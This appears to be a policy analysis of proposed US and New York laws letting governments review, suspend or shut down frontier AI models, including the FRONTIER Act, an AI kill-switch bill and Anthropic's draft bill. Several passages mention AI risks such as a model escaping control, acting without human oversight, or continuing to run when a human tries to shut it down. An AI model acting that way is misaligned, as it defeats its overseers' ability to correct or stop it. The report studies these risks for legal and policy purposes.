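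New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. No agency would have reviewed models before release, but the attorney general could have sued a developer for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

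Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. She wanted New York and California to hold developers to a single standard, and California had no ban. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill.

The ban was seriously flawed because a developer would have had to guess what "unreasonable" meant and would have learned the answer only in court, after release. Pesticide law uses the same word, but the EPA decides whether a pesticide meets the standard before it is sold. New York could have fixed the flaw by having an agency apply the standard. Instead, the final law created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services but included no ban for it to apply.

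### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December. Two House members, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another House bill introduced that day. In the Senate, the Democrat Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress.

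| Proposal | Models covered | Harm threshold | Burden of proof | Who decides | Remedy | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Those the Commerce Department's rules cover | Ability to enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Mostly developer | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Developer may release |
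| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Order lapses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing and earned $500 million in the prior year | A serious incident | Homeland Security, after an incident report | Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown | System keeps running |
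| Warner's bill | Models good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health | None for release | No showing of safety required | Nobody can refuse | Fine for withholding access | Developer may release after 21 days |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers' models | Near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department | Federal judge | Halt release or use | Model stays available |

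Only the American AI Security Act would create something close to a license. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. It could extend each review by another 30 days, though only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

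Under this bill, a developer may release its model if the NSA misses the deadline, much as drug makers could between 1938 and 1962. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also makes safety depend on staffing. If the NSA can review five models at a time and each review takes 60 days, it can finish about 30 a year. If developers submit 40 models and major updates in a year, about ten could be released unreviewed. The NSA could review the riskiest ones first, if it can identify them before testing.

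Warner's bill would also give the NSA access to a model, including its weights, 21 days before release, but the developer could ignore the agency's advice. A developer that withheld access would pay at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A company expecting billions in sales might choose to pay, although it would also risk a lawsuit from the attorney general. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would determine which capabilities are dangerous enough to bring a model under the law, so the test would not depend on computing power.

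### Emergency orders and shutdowns

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without prior approval. The Commerce Secretary could then stop the release, or restrict the model to certain users or purposes, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Information that anyone can already find elsewhere would not count, so the definition includes a rough test of marginal risk.

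A provisional order would take effect immediately and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supported the order. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. A Secretary who acted too slowly would lose the power to keep the product off the market, which the EPA does not lose when it is slow to act on a new chemical.

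Most of these rules would have helped Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, set a condition for lifting the order, and usually let the company fix the problem first. The Act would also make these orders the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. Officials could call that a different kind of risk and keep using export law.

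The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others. Its $500 million earnings threshold could also exempt a new system during its first year, unless regulators treat it as a version of an older one.

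The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so it is much better suited to an accident during testing, although an emergency order cannot prevent an unforeseen accident.

### Prospects for the bills

Three senators, including the majority leader John Thune, were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block models judged unsafe, and those decisions could be challenged in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models, and they had published no text by 14 September.

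Every bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before then. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. In September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

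Trahan and Obernolte disagree mainly about state law. The original bill would bar states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it a "bold bet" to replace the California, New York and Illinois laws with a federal one that might not survive review. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. That is safer while nobody knows which approach works, although companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules.

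Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants the government to have a narrower power to restrict models temporarily, which courts could review and Congress could override.

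### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June, Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety information was no longer enough and that governments needed legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) details the proposal, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An outside evaluator would review each company's assessment of four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that worsen the other three.

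The government agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency's power that legislators could choose among, such as forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk or requiring it to ask a court for every remedy.

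Forbidding the agency to use its own assessment would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, and the agency would need fewer experts. But the public would depend heavily on the evaluators. If an evaluator missed a danger that the NSA knew about from secret intelligence, the agency could not act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators and suggests assigning highly rated ones at random. That would help only if there were enough good evaluators, and Anthropic says a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet.

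The later draft bill gives the government less power to act. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The list omits automated research, which could make a model more dangerous long before anyone could foresee a particular attack. Baker Botts also notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has reached the bill's thresholds, so a judge would have no comparable case to consult.

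Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in how they turn out. Its draft would have required Lutnick to persuade a judge before stopping Fable 5. The parts that restrain the government therefore deserve more suspicion than the parts that cost Anthropic money, such as outside evaluation and fines that rise with revenue. The framework exempts developers below its revenue and spending thresholds, which weakens the usual charge that big companies want rules to keep out small competitors.

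### One contested model under three rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March. Based on its own tests, the developer estimates a 0.5% chance that criminals will use the model for a $10 billion cyberattack within a year. Government testers estimate a 5% chance. The outside evaluator finds both figures defensible and reaches no conclusion. The model would bring society $2 billion a year.

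Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the model to the NSA on 1 March, and the review can last until 30 April. The NSA recommends checking the identity of anyone who uses the model for hacking, and the developer must generally comply before release. The 60-day delay costs society about $330 million. If identity checks remove four-fifths of the risk, they prevent $400 million of expected damage by the government's estimate and $40 million by the developer's. The delay is worthwhile only if the government's testers are roughly right. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer can sell the model without the checks.

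Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release the model on 1 March, and the Secretary can order the same identity checks that day. The possible damage is far above $1 billion, but the bill does not define how likely a "material" risk must be or how soon the harm must be expected for a risk to be "imminent". The government's tests might well count as adequate evidence. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the Secretary would have a good chance of winning. But a Secretary who trusted the developer could choose not to issue an order.

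Under Anthropic's framework, with the limit on the agency's own judgment, the model would probably stay on sale. The government's 5% estimate would not count, and neither the developer nor the evaluator has found a significant risk, unless a 0.5% chance counts as significant. The agency could argue that the evaluator reached no conclusion because it had too little time. That argument might delay the developer's next model, but it would be a weak basis for restricting this one.

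The tests and the possible damage are the same in all three cases, so the result depends mostly on whose estimate the law accepts.

### Free speech and prior restraint

A developer could challenge any of these rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, used it to challenge American export rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops speech before it happens, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. That ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision.

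*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the model's weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody reads the trillions of numbers that make up the weights to learn an idea. Text that people produce with a model is probably protected too, because the First Amendment covers listeners as well as speakers. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions.

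If models do count as speech, the type of restraint matters a great deal. The government can almost never forbid a particular publication. In 1971 it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that direct, immediate and irreparable damage would surely follow. A licensing system can be lawful if it sets clear standards, makes decisions quickly, provides access to a court and puts the burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher expect judges to apply the same test to the licensing of AI models.

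Anthropic's draft bill would be the easiest to defend on those terms, because a judge would decide before the government could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary and sets short deadlines, but it generally allows no court review of a provisional order, which can last 45 days. The American AI Security Act also sets a deadline, but it may put the burden on the wrong party if a developer has to satisfy the NSA before releasing anything.

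Defenders of licensing reply that a safety test concerns what a model does, not which opinions it expresses. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software because they targeted what the software did. But function and expression are hard to separate in a language model, because it acts by producing text, and training it to refuse one subject can change its answers on others. A ban on instructions for biological weapons plainly regulates content, so it would be lawful only if it served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary.

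Mark and Scher think such a ban could survive a court challenge. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful negotiation to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was planning an imminent attack. The ruling supports acting on a prediction, though the judges knew the groups had already killed people. There is no similar history to support a forecast that a model might escape human control, and Mark and Scher concede that some courts may find it too abstract. They also favor restricting dangerous models, so a developer's lawyers would probably rate the government's chances lower.

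### Delegation to agencies

A developer could also argue that Congress had left the basic policy choice to an agency, when the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. Justice Rehnquist took that view in the benzene case. But the Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute for this reason in 1935, and it has usually required only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The "adequate protection" test for nuclear reactors has lasted since 1954, though it is much less specific than a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The American AI Security Act is more vulnerable to this argument because it leaves so much to the Commerce Department's rules.

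Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. This is a bigger problem for an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI than for one acting under a new law that expressly lets it stop AI models. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass such a law before an agency could license models.

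They worry more about speed, since an agency can spend years writing a rule for models that developers replace within months. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write most of its rules, and the Secretary's emergency power would not depend on those rules.
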